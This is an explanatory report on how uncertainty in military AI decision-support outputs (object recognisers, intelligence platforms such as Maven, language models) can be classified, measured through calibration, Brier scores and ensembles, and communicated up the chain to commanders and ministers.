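# Classifying and communicating uncertainty in AI outputs for defence decision-makers

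## What AI tells a military decision-maker

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to detect, rank, summarise or recommend, while a person formally decides. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such systems to find vehicles in satellite images, prioritise targets, condense reports and draft plans. Any of these outputs may be wrong. How much of that risk the decision-maker can see depends a good deal on the type of system and on how many people have handled the output.

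Organisations have used decision-support software since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*), and developers at first wrote its decision rules by hand. With machine learning, developers give a model many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. The resulting rule is stored in millions or billions of numerical settings, so even the developers cannot read through it to find where it will fail and have to test it instead.

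### Three sorts of output

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should say which system they mean. For uncertainty, the practical way to group systems is by what appears on the screen.

A recogniser takes in sensor data, like a drone's video or a radar return, and outputs a label and a number, such as "tank, 0.80". Armed forces use recognisers to pick out weapons, soldiers, vehicles and aircraft in live feeds. Some recognisers identify faces. Clearview AI, which claims to have 10 billion face images, has offered its system to Ukraine, though Wood and colleagues note that its overall reliability remains unclear. A recogniser's great advantage is that people can check its output. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US Army War College, points out that an operator can compare a "tank" label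 with the image, but adds that this is simpler in concept than in practice.

Platforms combine many sources and rank the results. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. It runs recognisers and text-analysis models over them and alerts users when a condition they have set is met. The user sees a map, an alert or a ranked list of targets or threats. A rank is a poor guide to uncertainty, because the best of ten weak candidates still comes first. Platforms also feed the output of one model into another. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter et al., 2024), a study commissioned by the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, warns that errors can then accumulate or interact in unforeseen ways.

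Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce fluent text, such as a summary of forty reports, a draft briefing or a proposed course of action. This text often comes without a confidence score, and it reads equally well whether the material behind it was solid or thin. Researchers are trying to make these models quantify and express their uncertainty for analysts. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, examines this effort from the user's side. Checking is also harder, because nobody can compare a plan with the facts before carrying it out.

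Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle, has a right answer, and more data or computing power often helps to find it. More data does not help in the same way with a mystery, such as what an enemy commander intends, and it may be impossible to tell when one has solved it. Recognisers mostly work on puzzles, but staff can ask a language model about either, and its answers will look much the same.

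### How widely armed forces use them

By late 2026 these systems are ordinary equipment in the US forces. The Maven Smart System, another Palantir platform, fuses intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The growth came during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO's version reached initial operating capability this year, and all 32 member states have access. However, the colonel in charge says some mid-level officers would rather keep using PowerPoint (Forces News, *Melting the frozen middle*). Adoption remains uneven across the European allies,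 according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research centre ICDS.

Language models have spread faster still. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal to commercial models including Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, opened in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and about half a million were using it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Within days, Graham (2026) reported another official's higher count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The Pentagon plans to put such models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

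All these numbers measure how widely the systems are used, not how accurate they are, and most come from officials who are promoting them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the American military began using AI in targeting there. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, but the investigation also found no evidence that AI had reduced harm.

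### Confidence score, calibration and base rate

A confidence score is the number a model attaches to its own output. A recogniser shown a picture of a vehicle might return "tank 0.80, lorry 0.15, bus 0.05". Many recognisers divide a total of 1 among the labels they have. If the vehicle is a combine harvester and the model has no label for it, the whole total still goes to tank, lorry and bus.

A score of 0.80 can be read as an 80% probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose someone checks 100 detections that the model scored at 80%. If about 80 are tanks, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 55 are, it is overconfident, and its 80% is better read as something nearer 55%. This test requires the true answer for every case, which is hard to get in war.

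The base rate is the proportion of examined cases that are the thing being sought. Suppose a recogniser catches 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Among 10,000 vehicles of which 100 are launchers, it will flag 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so only about 15% of its flags are right. If half of the vehicles were launchers, the same recogniser would flag 4,500 launchers and 250 others, and about 95% of its flags would be right. An operator who sees only the flags, and does not know how many launchers are in the area, cannot tell which situation applies.

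### How likely, and on what evidence

The likelihood of an event and the quality of the evidence for it are separate, and a single number tends to blur the two. Suppose analysts put the chance that an enemy brigade will move within two days at 70%. They might base that on one intercepted telephone call, or on several calls, fresh imagery and a reliable informant, all in agreement. The likelihood is 70% either way, but if they have only the one call, a single new report could bring it down to 20%.

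British intelligence analysts state likelihood separately from analytic confidence, which is the soundness of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. They express likelihood with the Probability Yardstick, a standard set of terms tied to ranges of probability, and analytic confidence with the Analytical Confidence Rating.

A recogniser's confidence score is a measure of likelihood, despite its name. It does not reflect whether the image is a week old or whether the model was tested on snow-covered ground, so a person has to assess these separately. Part of that assessment is whether the uncertainty comes from chance in the scene or from gaps in what the model's makers know, because more data can reduce only the latter.

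### From the sensor to the minister

In an invented but ordinary case, a drone films a vehicle under trees, and recognition software labels it "missile launcher, 0.82". Displays and procedures differ between forces, but the output might travel as follows.

| Person | What arrives | What that person can still see of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The video with a box, a label and a score | The haze, the branches and the 0.82; seldom how often scores of 0.82 have proved right |
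| Analyst | The detection, next to intercepts, reports and other models' outputs | Whether other sources agree; the model's error rates and the origin of its training data, if someone provides them |
| Commander | A symbol on a map or a line in a ranked list, with staff advice | Whatever doubts the staff mention |
| Minister | A sentence in a written assessment | A term for likelihood, a statement of analytic confidence and perhaps a note that AI played a part |

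Hughes and colleagues think that information about a model's performance must be condensed as it moves up to decision-makers. They propose that analysts receive several technical measures, including precision (the share of the model's flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it flags). Analysts should reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps them choose the Yardstick term and write the statement of analytic confidence, both of which busy ministers take at face value. Most of the people the researchers consulted thought that the final product usually needed no information about AI beyond the fact that it was used, because the analyst is responsible for weighing the model's limits.

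The arrangement is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the analyst. If the analyst misjudges the model, nobody higher up would be able to tell. British intelligence has had this problem without AI. The Butler Review of 2004 found that key judgements on Iraq's weapons did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence.

AI also changes the work of the staff between the system and the decision-maker. Pfaff cites a Georgetown University study of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire support staff used AI to do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. Staff now spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. This is a gain, but staff who assembled the information by hand also saw which parts of it were weak. Pfaff warns that staff may treat probability as certainty.

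Senior officials may be wary of intelligence produced by AI. Hughes and colleagues ran an exercise in which 16 of them, from across the UK government, responded to a fictional election threat using the output of an invented AI classifier. They questioned the AI material much harder than they would other intelligence and wanted it backed up by sources a person could interpret. They trusted AI more to spot an event than to explain its cause. One participant, who said they knew little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". This is limited evidence, because the exercise observed only 16 people in an invented crisis and took place in January 2024, before language models were widely used at work. The researchers expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became more familiar.

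*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, argues that military AI needs the trust of operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. Judging by the table, these groups would have to base that trust on very different things. The operator has the video, while the minister has little to go on except the reputation of the people and procedures lower down.

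### Why defence is harder than most fields

Military decision-makers who use AI in war have few of the advantages of a bank that uses a model to score loan applications. The bank eventually finds out which borrowers repaid, has millions of past loans to learn from, and can write off a bad one.

The enemy is trying to make the model wrong. A well-built decoy launcher will get a high score because it looks like a real one, and an enemy who learns what the model responds to can use that knowledge to hide or disguise real launchers.

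Moreover, checking calibration requires knowing whether the AI's outputs were correct, and often nobody ever finds out. After a strike, there may be nobody on the ground to establish what the vehicle was. Plans and judgements of intent are harder still to assess because, as Pfaff observes, the best available plan may fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

Data are scarce because wars are rare and differ from one another. A model trained on images from one theatre may encounter different terrain and equipment in the next. Some models suit only one narrow setting, and participants in the British study asked how anyone could ever establish a track record for such a model.

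Time also limits how far a decision-maker can check AI outputs. AI helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer puts the total at 13,000 in 38 days, an average of roughly one every four minutes. That average shows how much checking there was to do, but not how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work in parallel and plan some targets long in advance. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. But Hughes and colleagues note that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time that the AI saved.

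Finally, the errors are irreversible. No later correction helps the victims of a mistaken strike, such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran. But a launcher that the recogniser missed may fire, and that harm cannot be undone either, so waiting for certainty is not necessarily the safe choice.

### Two meanings of "escalation"

Someone who is unsure and has time can pass the case to someone else. In software and office work, "escalating" a case means sending it to a supervisor, but soldiers and diplomats use "escalation" to mean the worsening of a conflict through more force, more targets or wider aims. A log entry that reads "alert escalated" could mean either. It is safer to use "referral upward" for passing an uncertain case to another person or a higher authority, and to keep "escalation" for the conflict.

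A duty officer who refers a doubtful missile warning to headquarters may prevent a war, because headquarters has other sensors that have detected no missile. But the referral may instead put an alarming, unverified report in front of a head of government who has minutes to respond.

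## Which kind of uncertainty is it?

Someone who doubts an AI output can wait, collect more information, ask a colleague or refer the case upward. The reason for the doubt determines which of these will help. Waiting an hour may help if haze is obscuring a camera's view, but it won't make an inflatable decoy look any less convincing.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, looked at schemes for classifying uncertainty in climate research, medicine and other fields and found no consensus on a general one. Four ways of classifying uncertainty are useful for AI in defence, and all four apply to a single detection. They sort it by whether more knowledge would reduce it, where it comes from, whether it concerns a fact or the evidence for it, and who is aware of it.

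### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in what is observed, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model or in its makers' knowledge, and better data or models could reduce it.

Recognisers are subject to both kinds of uncertainty. If smoke hides half of a vehicle, a launcher and a lorry may look identical in the visible half, and training on more pictures of half-hidden vehicles would not help the recogniser tell them apart. If the recogniser is uncertain because its training data contained no launchers in snow, adding pictures of them would probably help. A programme manager would therefore buy better sensors to deal with smoke and more training images to deal with snow.

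The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can move. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the uncertainty would have become epistemic. Similarly, some radars can detect objects through smoke that blocks a camera. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. "Irreducible" therefore means that the uncertainty can't be reduced with the present sensors and model. A staff officer who thinks it means that nothing can be done may not request a radar that could help.

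### Can anyone separate the two?

Researchers disagree about whether a prediction's uncertainty can be divided into these two parts at all. The most influential recipe, from Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis at Cambridge, compares the predictions of many plausible versions of a model. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between them

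Researchers commonly call the average entropy "aleatoric" and the disagreement "epistemic". Suppose ten versions of a recogniser assess the same vehicle. If all ten give a 50% chance that it is a launcher, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If five give 100% and five give 0%, the average probability and the total uncertainty are the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic. An operator who saw only the average probability could not tell these situations apart, so the split looks useful.

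But other reasonable definitions give different answers. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a case in which only two candidate models remain, each predicting a different outcome with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by how much the models disagree. Under another definition, it falls as the set of plausible models shrinks, so with only two left it is close to zero.

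Experiments have not separated the two cleanly either. In *Position* (2025), the same researchers describe tests of formulas meant to estimate either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Both types of formula were about equally good at spotting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be an epistemic task, and at predicting noise in human labels, which is supposed to be an aleatoric one. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that nobody can split the two exactly.

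The most relevant result for defence is a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), which constructs an outcome that depends entirely on a hidden binary fact. This uncertainty is not chance, because anyone who knew the fact would know the outcome. But the data the model receives in use carry no information about the fact, so more of the same data cannot reduce the uncertainty, while one observation of a different kind removes it. A good decoy poses a similar problem, because a single look from the ground may identify it when ten thousand more overhead photographs may not.

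Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few. They distinguish how uncertain a prediction is, how much that uncertainty would fall with more data, how well the model performs, and how much the data vary.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) summarises a reply to critics of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In that reply, Yusuf Sale and colleagues argue that the critics have found flaws in particular formulas, not in the distinction itself. They say that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one is allowed to change, such as the amount of data, the features measured or the type of model, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another.

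Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms make sense once someone names the resource. They trained models on an artificial problem with known probabilities. A neural network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it more uncertain and brought its predictions closer to the true probabilities. Networks with only one or two internal units were more uncertain than they should have been, and more data did not fix this. Larger networks trained on 20,000 examples did not have this excess uncertainty, which the usual reading would attribute to noise in the data.

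The critics have a strong case against the formulas, and Sale's group has a good defence of the idea behind them. Staff can still use the distinction by asking what would reduce the uncertainty and whether they can get it in time. They should be much more careful with a display that gives each kind its own number, whatever method produced the numbers. They should also ask what the words mean, because people use them loosely. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) classes a language model's wrong answer as "epistemic" if the reasoning sounds confident and "aleatoric" if it hedges, regardless of whether more data would help.

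### Where the doubt comes from

Another approach is to sort uncertainty by its source. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI*, identify four:

- **Data** may be inaccurate, out of date, incomplete or inconsistent, or may contain too few examples of one class.
- **The model** only approximates the relation between input and output, so it would be uncertain even if its data were perfect.
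- **The explanation method** is software that tries to show why a model gave its output, for instance by highlighting part of an image. Some methods involve chance, so two runs on one image can highlight different parts.
- **The human** may misunderstand the task, the data or the score, and people differ in their attitude to risk.

This scheme is useful because it suggests who should fix the problem. Whoever maintains the database can replace an old record, developers can retrain a model, and instructors can teach operators what a score means. Users still need to ask what would reduce the doubt. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against confusing the source of an uncertainty with its nature. Uncertainty from data, for example, can be of either kind, since sensor noise is usually aleatoric, while missing training images cause epistemic uncertainty.

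The taxonomy is preliminary. Förster and colleagues drew on 143 papers but had not yet interviewed the outside experts they planned to consult. It is also a civilian scheme, with no separate category for data that an enemy has deliberately corrupted or for messages partly lost over a radio link.

The US Army Research Laboratory paper *Data Sources and the Uncertainty of Information (UoI) Experimental Research* (Raglin, Emlet and colleagues, 2022) lists four sources of uncertainty: the information itself, the network that carries it, the devices that collect it and the visualisation that presents it. It also describes seven types of uncertainty, in which information is inconsistent, corrupt, disjoint, incomplete, imprecise, complicated or questionable.

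Twenty-six soldiers at Fort Irwin ranked the four sources of uncertainty from 1 (least concerning) to 4 (most concerning) in two scenarios. In the first, they had to escort a supply convoy with few attacks expected. Thirteen soldiers were most concerned about information, nine about the network, three about visualisation and one about devices. In the second, they had to defend a valley of farming villages against a militia, using threat reports from several sources. The most common rank for information was 3, and ten soldiers ranked visualisation least concerning. Opinion on the network was divided, with ranks 2 and 4 equally common.

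This evidence is thin because the sample is small and the soldiers ranked what would worry them, which may not be what causes most errors. Raglin and colleagues give the general order as information, devices, networks and visualisation, but that is hard to reconcile with the convoy scenario, where nine soldiers put the network first and only one chose devices. The rankings also cover the four sources, so they do not show which of the seven types soldiers worry about most. Displays may still cause harm despite the low rank for visualisation, since a person who has misread a display may not notice.

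### The fact and the evidence for it

Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about a fact, a number or a hypothesis, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the knowledge behind it. Their example is a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The direct uncertainty is easy to quantify, since the chance of heads is one half, or about 51% if the coin started heads-up. But if the person who supplied the coin may be a trickster, it could have two heads. Uncertainty about how far to trust the coin is indirect, and it is hard to quantify.

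The same distinction exists in court. A forensic scientist may testify that the chance of a random person's DNA matching the sample is one in 10 million. A lawyer may then ask about contamination or the size of the database behind that figure. The lawyer's questions may change how much weight the jury gives the probability, even though they don't produce a new one.

The British practice of stating likelihood apart from analytic confidence follows the same division, and a recogniser's confidence score covers only the direct part.

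A single scale that mixes the two can mislead. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category because the evidence that each causes cancer is equally convincing, and many people have wrongly concluded that they are equally dangerous. A "high confidence" tag on a detection has the same defect if it could mean either a high score or a well-tested model.

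### Known and unknown

The best-known scheme comes from a press conference on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, whether there was evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. According to the transcript in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and that the last tend to be the difficult ones.

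Rumsfeld later defined the terms in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*. A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that people are aware of, such as the exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme. An unknown unknown is a gap they are not aware of, and Rumsfeld's example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. He first heard a version of the phrase in the late 1990s, while serving on a commission that assessed missile threats. Its members worried that intelligence briefers were treating a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. The same warning applies to users of AI, because a forest may not be empty even if a recogniser flags nothing in it.

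The same press conference shows the limits of the scheme. A reporter objected that the question had been about evidence, not about something unknowable. Unknown unknowns exist whatever Iraq was doing, so they cannot support a claim about Iraq. Likewise, "the model may have failures nobody has thought of" is true of every output, so it gives no reason to doubt one more than another. Another reporter asked whether the Iraqi link was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld declined to say. It could not have been, because any danger someone can ask about has already been thought of.

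Known unknowns are easier to work with. Much of the briefing concerned a missile strike by a CIA drone at Zhawar Kili in Afghanistan. The operators had judged that the people they were watching belonged to Al Qaeda, but reports from the region suggested the missile had killed three civilians collecting scrap metal. The identity of the dead was a known unknown, and investigators were collecting material from the site and interviewing people nearby.

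The kind of uncertainty also depends on whose knowledge is meant. In another version from 2002, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Rumsfeld spoke of significant events that intelligence services had missed for up to 13 years. Whoever was behind those events had known about them all along.

Staff can allow for surprises they cannot name. Boschetti uses the example of a pack of cards in *Considering uncertainty, awareness and ambiguity as a three-dimensional space*. The chances of red and black add up to 1 only if the pack has no other colours, such as yellow. A recogniser that divides its whole score among tank, lorry and bus relies on the same assumption that the list is complete. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest adding a "none of the above" category, though they admit that its probability is hard to estimate.

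Some researchers treat this as a separate kind of uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in a 2026 paper also called *Position*, want to add uncertainty about the domain to the aleatoric and epistemic kinds.

### Failures that are certain to come

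In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) applied Rumsfeld's term to military autonomous systems. Holland Michel argues that such a system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used to develop and test it. It will often not get such data in war, because conditions are harsh, changeable and complex, and the enemy interferes. Nobody can therefore expect it always to perform as well in the field as it did in tests. Some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. In a statement that UNIDIR (2021) released with the report, Holland Michel called the failure modes of these systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

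The term "known unknown" fits such failures well when people know the type of failure but not when it will occur. An insurer knows that some houses will burn down, but not which ones, and can still set a premium. An army that knows the enemy uses decoys can likewise estimate how many of its detections are decoys, train its operators and buy a second sensor.

The term "known unknown" fits less well if the form of the failure is also unforeseeable. Rumsfeld thought that the right questions might fill in a known unknown, but nobody can ask the right question about a failure they cannot imagine. The official who decides whether to field the system still faces a known unknown, because they know only that something will go wrong. For an operator looking at one detection, the particular failure is an unknown unknown, and no score or warning will reflect it. Engineers can test for failures they can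 describe, but for the rest a force can only leave a margin for error, for example by requiring a second source, limiting where the system operates and making sure that someone can stop it.

Developers can foresee smoke, snow, decoys and old maps, so "impossible to anticipate" is too strong a description of all these failures. A developer who did not test for those conditions cannot blame the nature of AI. Other complex weapons also fail in unforeseen ways, so Holland Michel goes too far in calling autonomous systems unique in this respect. The difference is one of degree, but it is large because a learned model can meet an endless variety of scenes.

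The report covers autonomous systems, but its argument about data applies equally to decision-support systems, which may use the same recognisers. A person making the final decision may catch an error, but only if there is a visible sign of it.

### The fourth cell

Rumsfeld's answer covered three of the four combinations of known and unknown. Boschetti includes the fourth, the unknown known. In an organisation, this is information that someone has recorded but that never reaches the decision-maker.

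| | The decision-maker is aware of it | The decision-maker is unaware of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone in the organisation has the answer** | Known known: the model's error rate, stated in the briefing | Unknown known: a test report showing that the model fails in snow, filed with the procurement office |
| **Nobody in the organisation has the answer** | Known unknown: whether this launcher is a decoy | Unknown unknown: a failure that nobody has thought of |

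The Iraq intelligence that the Butler Review examined is an example from before AI. According to van der Bles and colleagues, the original assessments expressed uncertainty that the government's 2002 public dossier removed or did not make clear enough. People who formed their view from the dossier did not see those doubts. An analyst's unread note on the school in Minab is a more recent example.

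Unlike the other gaps, unknown knowns require somebody to find information the organisation already holds and put it in front of the decision-maker. More sensors and training data don't help, and may make things worse by giving staff more to read. A large organisation cannot send everything to everyone, so it has to decide in advance which facts must accompany an output, such as the date of a record or the conditions in which a model is known to fail.

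### One launcher, five doubts

Suppose a recogniser labels a vehicle "missile launcher, 0.87". Each of the following cases has the same score but a different reason for doubt.

*Haze* blurs the outline, so with this camera the uncertainty is largely aleatoric. The score may already reflect it if the developers checked calibration in haze. If they checked only in clear air, there is also epistemic uncertainty.

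*An unfamiliar model* of vehicle is one that was missing from the training data. The uncertainty is epistemic, and the score may not reflect it at all, because a recogniser can misidentify something new and still give a high score. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data encountered in use "distribution shift".

*A decoy* lowers the chance that a high-scoring vehicle is real. Suppose 87% of detections with this score turn out to be launchers or decoys, and the enemy has put out three decoys for every real launcher. If the recogniser cannot tell them apart, the chance that a given detection is a real launcher is 0.87 × ¼, or about 22%. The ratio of decoys to launchers is a guess, and the enemy can change it.

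*An old record* is a problem with the evidence around the detection. The platform's database lists the site as a missile base, and staff treat this as confirmation, but nobody has checked the entry for four years. If another office has since recorded that the missile unit left, its departure is an unknown known.

Uncertainty can also come from *an ambiguous category*. The image is clear, and everyone agrees that the vehicle fires unguided rockets, but whether it counts as a "missile launcher" depends on who wrote the list of labels and why. Someone has to settle the definition. Boschetti calls this sort of problem ambiguity and points out that more information does not reduce it.

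The table sets out what to do in each case, with a last row for whatever nobody has thought of.

| Kind | How it shows | What reduces it | Who can act | What to tell the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Haze:** aleatoric with this camera | Blurred image; the label changes from frame to frame | Clearer air, a closer pass or radar | Operator, or whoever assigns sensors | "The camera cannot settle this. Radar could in 20 minutes." |
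| **Unfamiliar model:** epistemic | Often no sign in the score; an expert notices odd features, or the type is missing from the list of training data | An expert's opinion now; new training images later | Analyst now; developers later | "The software was not trained on this type, so disregard the 0.87." |
| **Decoy:** known unknown, caused by the enemy | High score, but no heat, tracks, crew or radio traffic | A different kind of observation, not more of the same images | Analyst and whoever assigns sensors | "It looks like a launcher. We have not ruled out a decoy, and the enemy uses them here." |
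| **Old record:** indirect; an unknown known if another office has newer information | An old date, or none; sources that all copy one entry | A fresh check of the site; a search of other offices' files | Analyst and the owner of the database | "The site record is four years old and does not confirm the detection." |
| **Ambiguous category:** ontological | People agree on what they see but not on what to call it | A definition suited to the decision | Commander, with legal and technical advisers | "It fires unguided rockets. Does your order cover that?" |
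| **Unknown unknown** | No sign beforehand | Nothing aimed at it; independent sources and the ability to stop limit the harm | Commander, and those who approve the system for use | "These are the checks we made. If we are wrong, we can still call it off until this point." |

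## Putting a number on the uncertainty

A score of 0.87 is useful only if someone knows how often detections with that score are right. Engineers can measure this and correct the score in several ways. The methods differ in the kind of uncertainty they capture, the access to the model they require and the computing time they take. Methods for recognisers are easier to test than those for language models, because a recogniser chooses from a fixed list of labels.

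### Why a raw score is not a probability

The neural network inside a recogniser first computes a number, called a logit, for each label. Logits can be any size, so a formula called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. If the logits for tank, lorry and bus are 3, 1 and 0, the powers are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the shares are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

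This calculation doesn't depend on how often the network is right. Training also tends to make the shares too extreme, because it rewards the network for moving the correct label's share closer to 1 even on images it already labels correctly. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that deep networks are systematically overconfident. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared images, still starts from that finding and adds that calibration is harder for detectors, which have to locate objects as well as label them. A detector's score partly reflects how well its box fits the object, and most of any image is background.

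Military target recognition lags in measuring uncertainty. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that identifies targets in radar images, lists measuring uncertainty among the tasks for future research.

### Two ways to mark a score

Suppose a recogniser gives 100 detections a score of 0.9 each, and 70 of them are right. The calibration gap is the average score minus the share that were right, so here it is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

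The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the detection was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better:

- 70 right detections: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each, or 0.7 in total
- 30 wrong detections: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each, or 24.3 in total
- Brier score: 25 ÷ 100 = 0.25

If the recogniser had scored all 100 detections at 0.7, the calibration gap would have been zero and the Brier score 0.21. That 0.21 remains because giving every detection the same score does not separate the 70 right detections from the 30 wrong ones. A better recogniser might score 50 detections at 0.9, with 45 right, and the other 50 at 0.5, with 25 right. Its calibration gap would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.17, and an analyst with time to check only half the detections would know which half to check.

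Many papers report a third figure, expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by score, measure the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result depends on how many bins they use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring this error close to zero just by giving its overall accuracy as the score for every prediction. Anyone buying a system should therefore ask for the Brier score as well.

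All of these figures are estimates. If 70 of 100 detections were right, the long-run rate could plausibly be between about 61% and 79%, so a test of this size cannot show whether the correct score is 0.65 or 0.75.

### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the trained network's scores without changing the network. Engineers run the recogniser on cases with known answers that they held back from training, then fit a formula that adjusts its scores to match how often it was right.

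The simplest formula, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, T. For a yes-or-no score of 0.9, the logit is the natural logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or about 2.2. If T is 2.6, the new logit is 0.85, which converts back to a score of 0.70. The same T turns a score of 0.99 into 0.85. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling cannot reduce accuracy, because the same label still has the highest score.

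The correction doesn't improve the order of the cases either. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) explains that if one prediction was more uncertain than another before the correction, it still is afterwards. A unit that sends its least certain 10% of detections to an analyst will therefore send the same ones as before, but one that sends everything below 0.8 will send more, including, in this example, all the detections that used to score 0.9.

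Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it can also correct scores that are all too high or all too low. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested both formulas on two standard object detectors, using their scores to estimate whether patches of an image were empty. Expected calibration error was 0.99 before correction, 0.54 after temperature scaling and 0.002 after Platt scaling. But the improvement from Platt scaling held only for patches of the size used to fit the formula. At other sizes, the detectors were about as badly calibrated as before. The underlying problem is that a detector gives no probability that an area is empty, so neither formula has a suitable score to correct.

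Recalibration takes almost no computation, and most of the effort goes into collecting cases with known answers. The corrected score reflects whatever made the recogniser wrong in those cases, whether haze or gaps in training, but only on average, so it does not specifically flag a single vehicle of an unfamiliar type. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that recalibrated scores stayed reliable on new data that resembled the data used for the correction, but in war new data often differs from it.

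### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that all assess the same input. Engineers can make one by training the same network several times from different random starting points. The average of the models' scores replaces the single score, and the disagreement between the scores is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. The average still reflects noise in the image, since haze will lower every model's confidence.

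Five networks take about five times as much computing as one, both to train and to run, which is a serious drawback on a small drone. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout saves training and memory by using one network, but it still has to run that network several times on each image, with random parts switched off. Neither method helps much if every network or run makes the same mistake. Five networks that learned from the same pictures of launchers may all give a good decoy a score of 0.95 for being a launcher.

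The members need not be of the same type. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) combined four kinds of classifier to tell a combat pilot whether an aircraft was, for example, a fighter, a bomber or an airliner. Each classifier used short stretches of data on position, speed, acceleration, turn rate and radar reflection, so that the pilot would get an early answer that improved over time.

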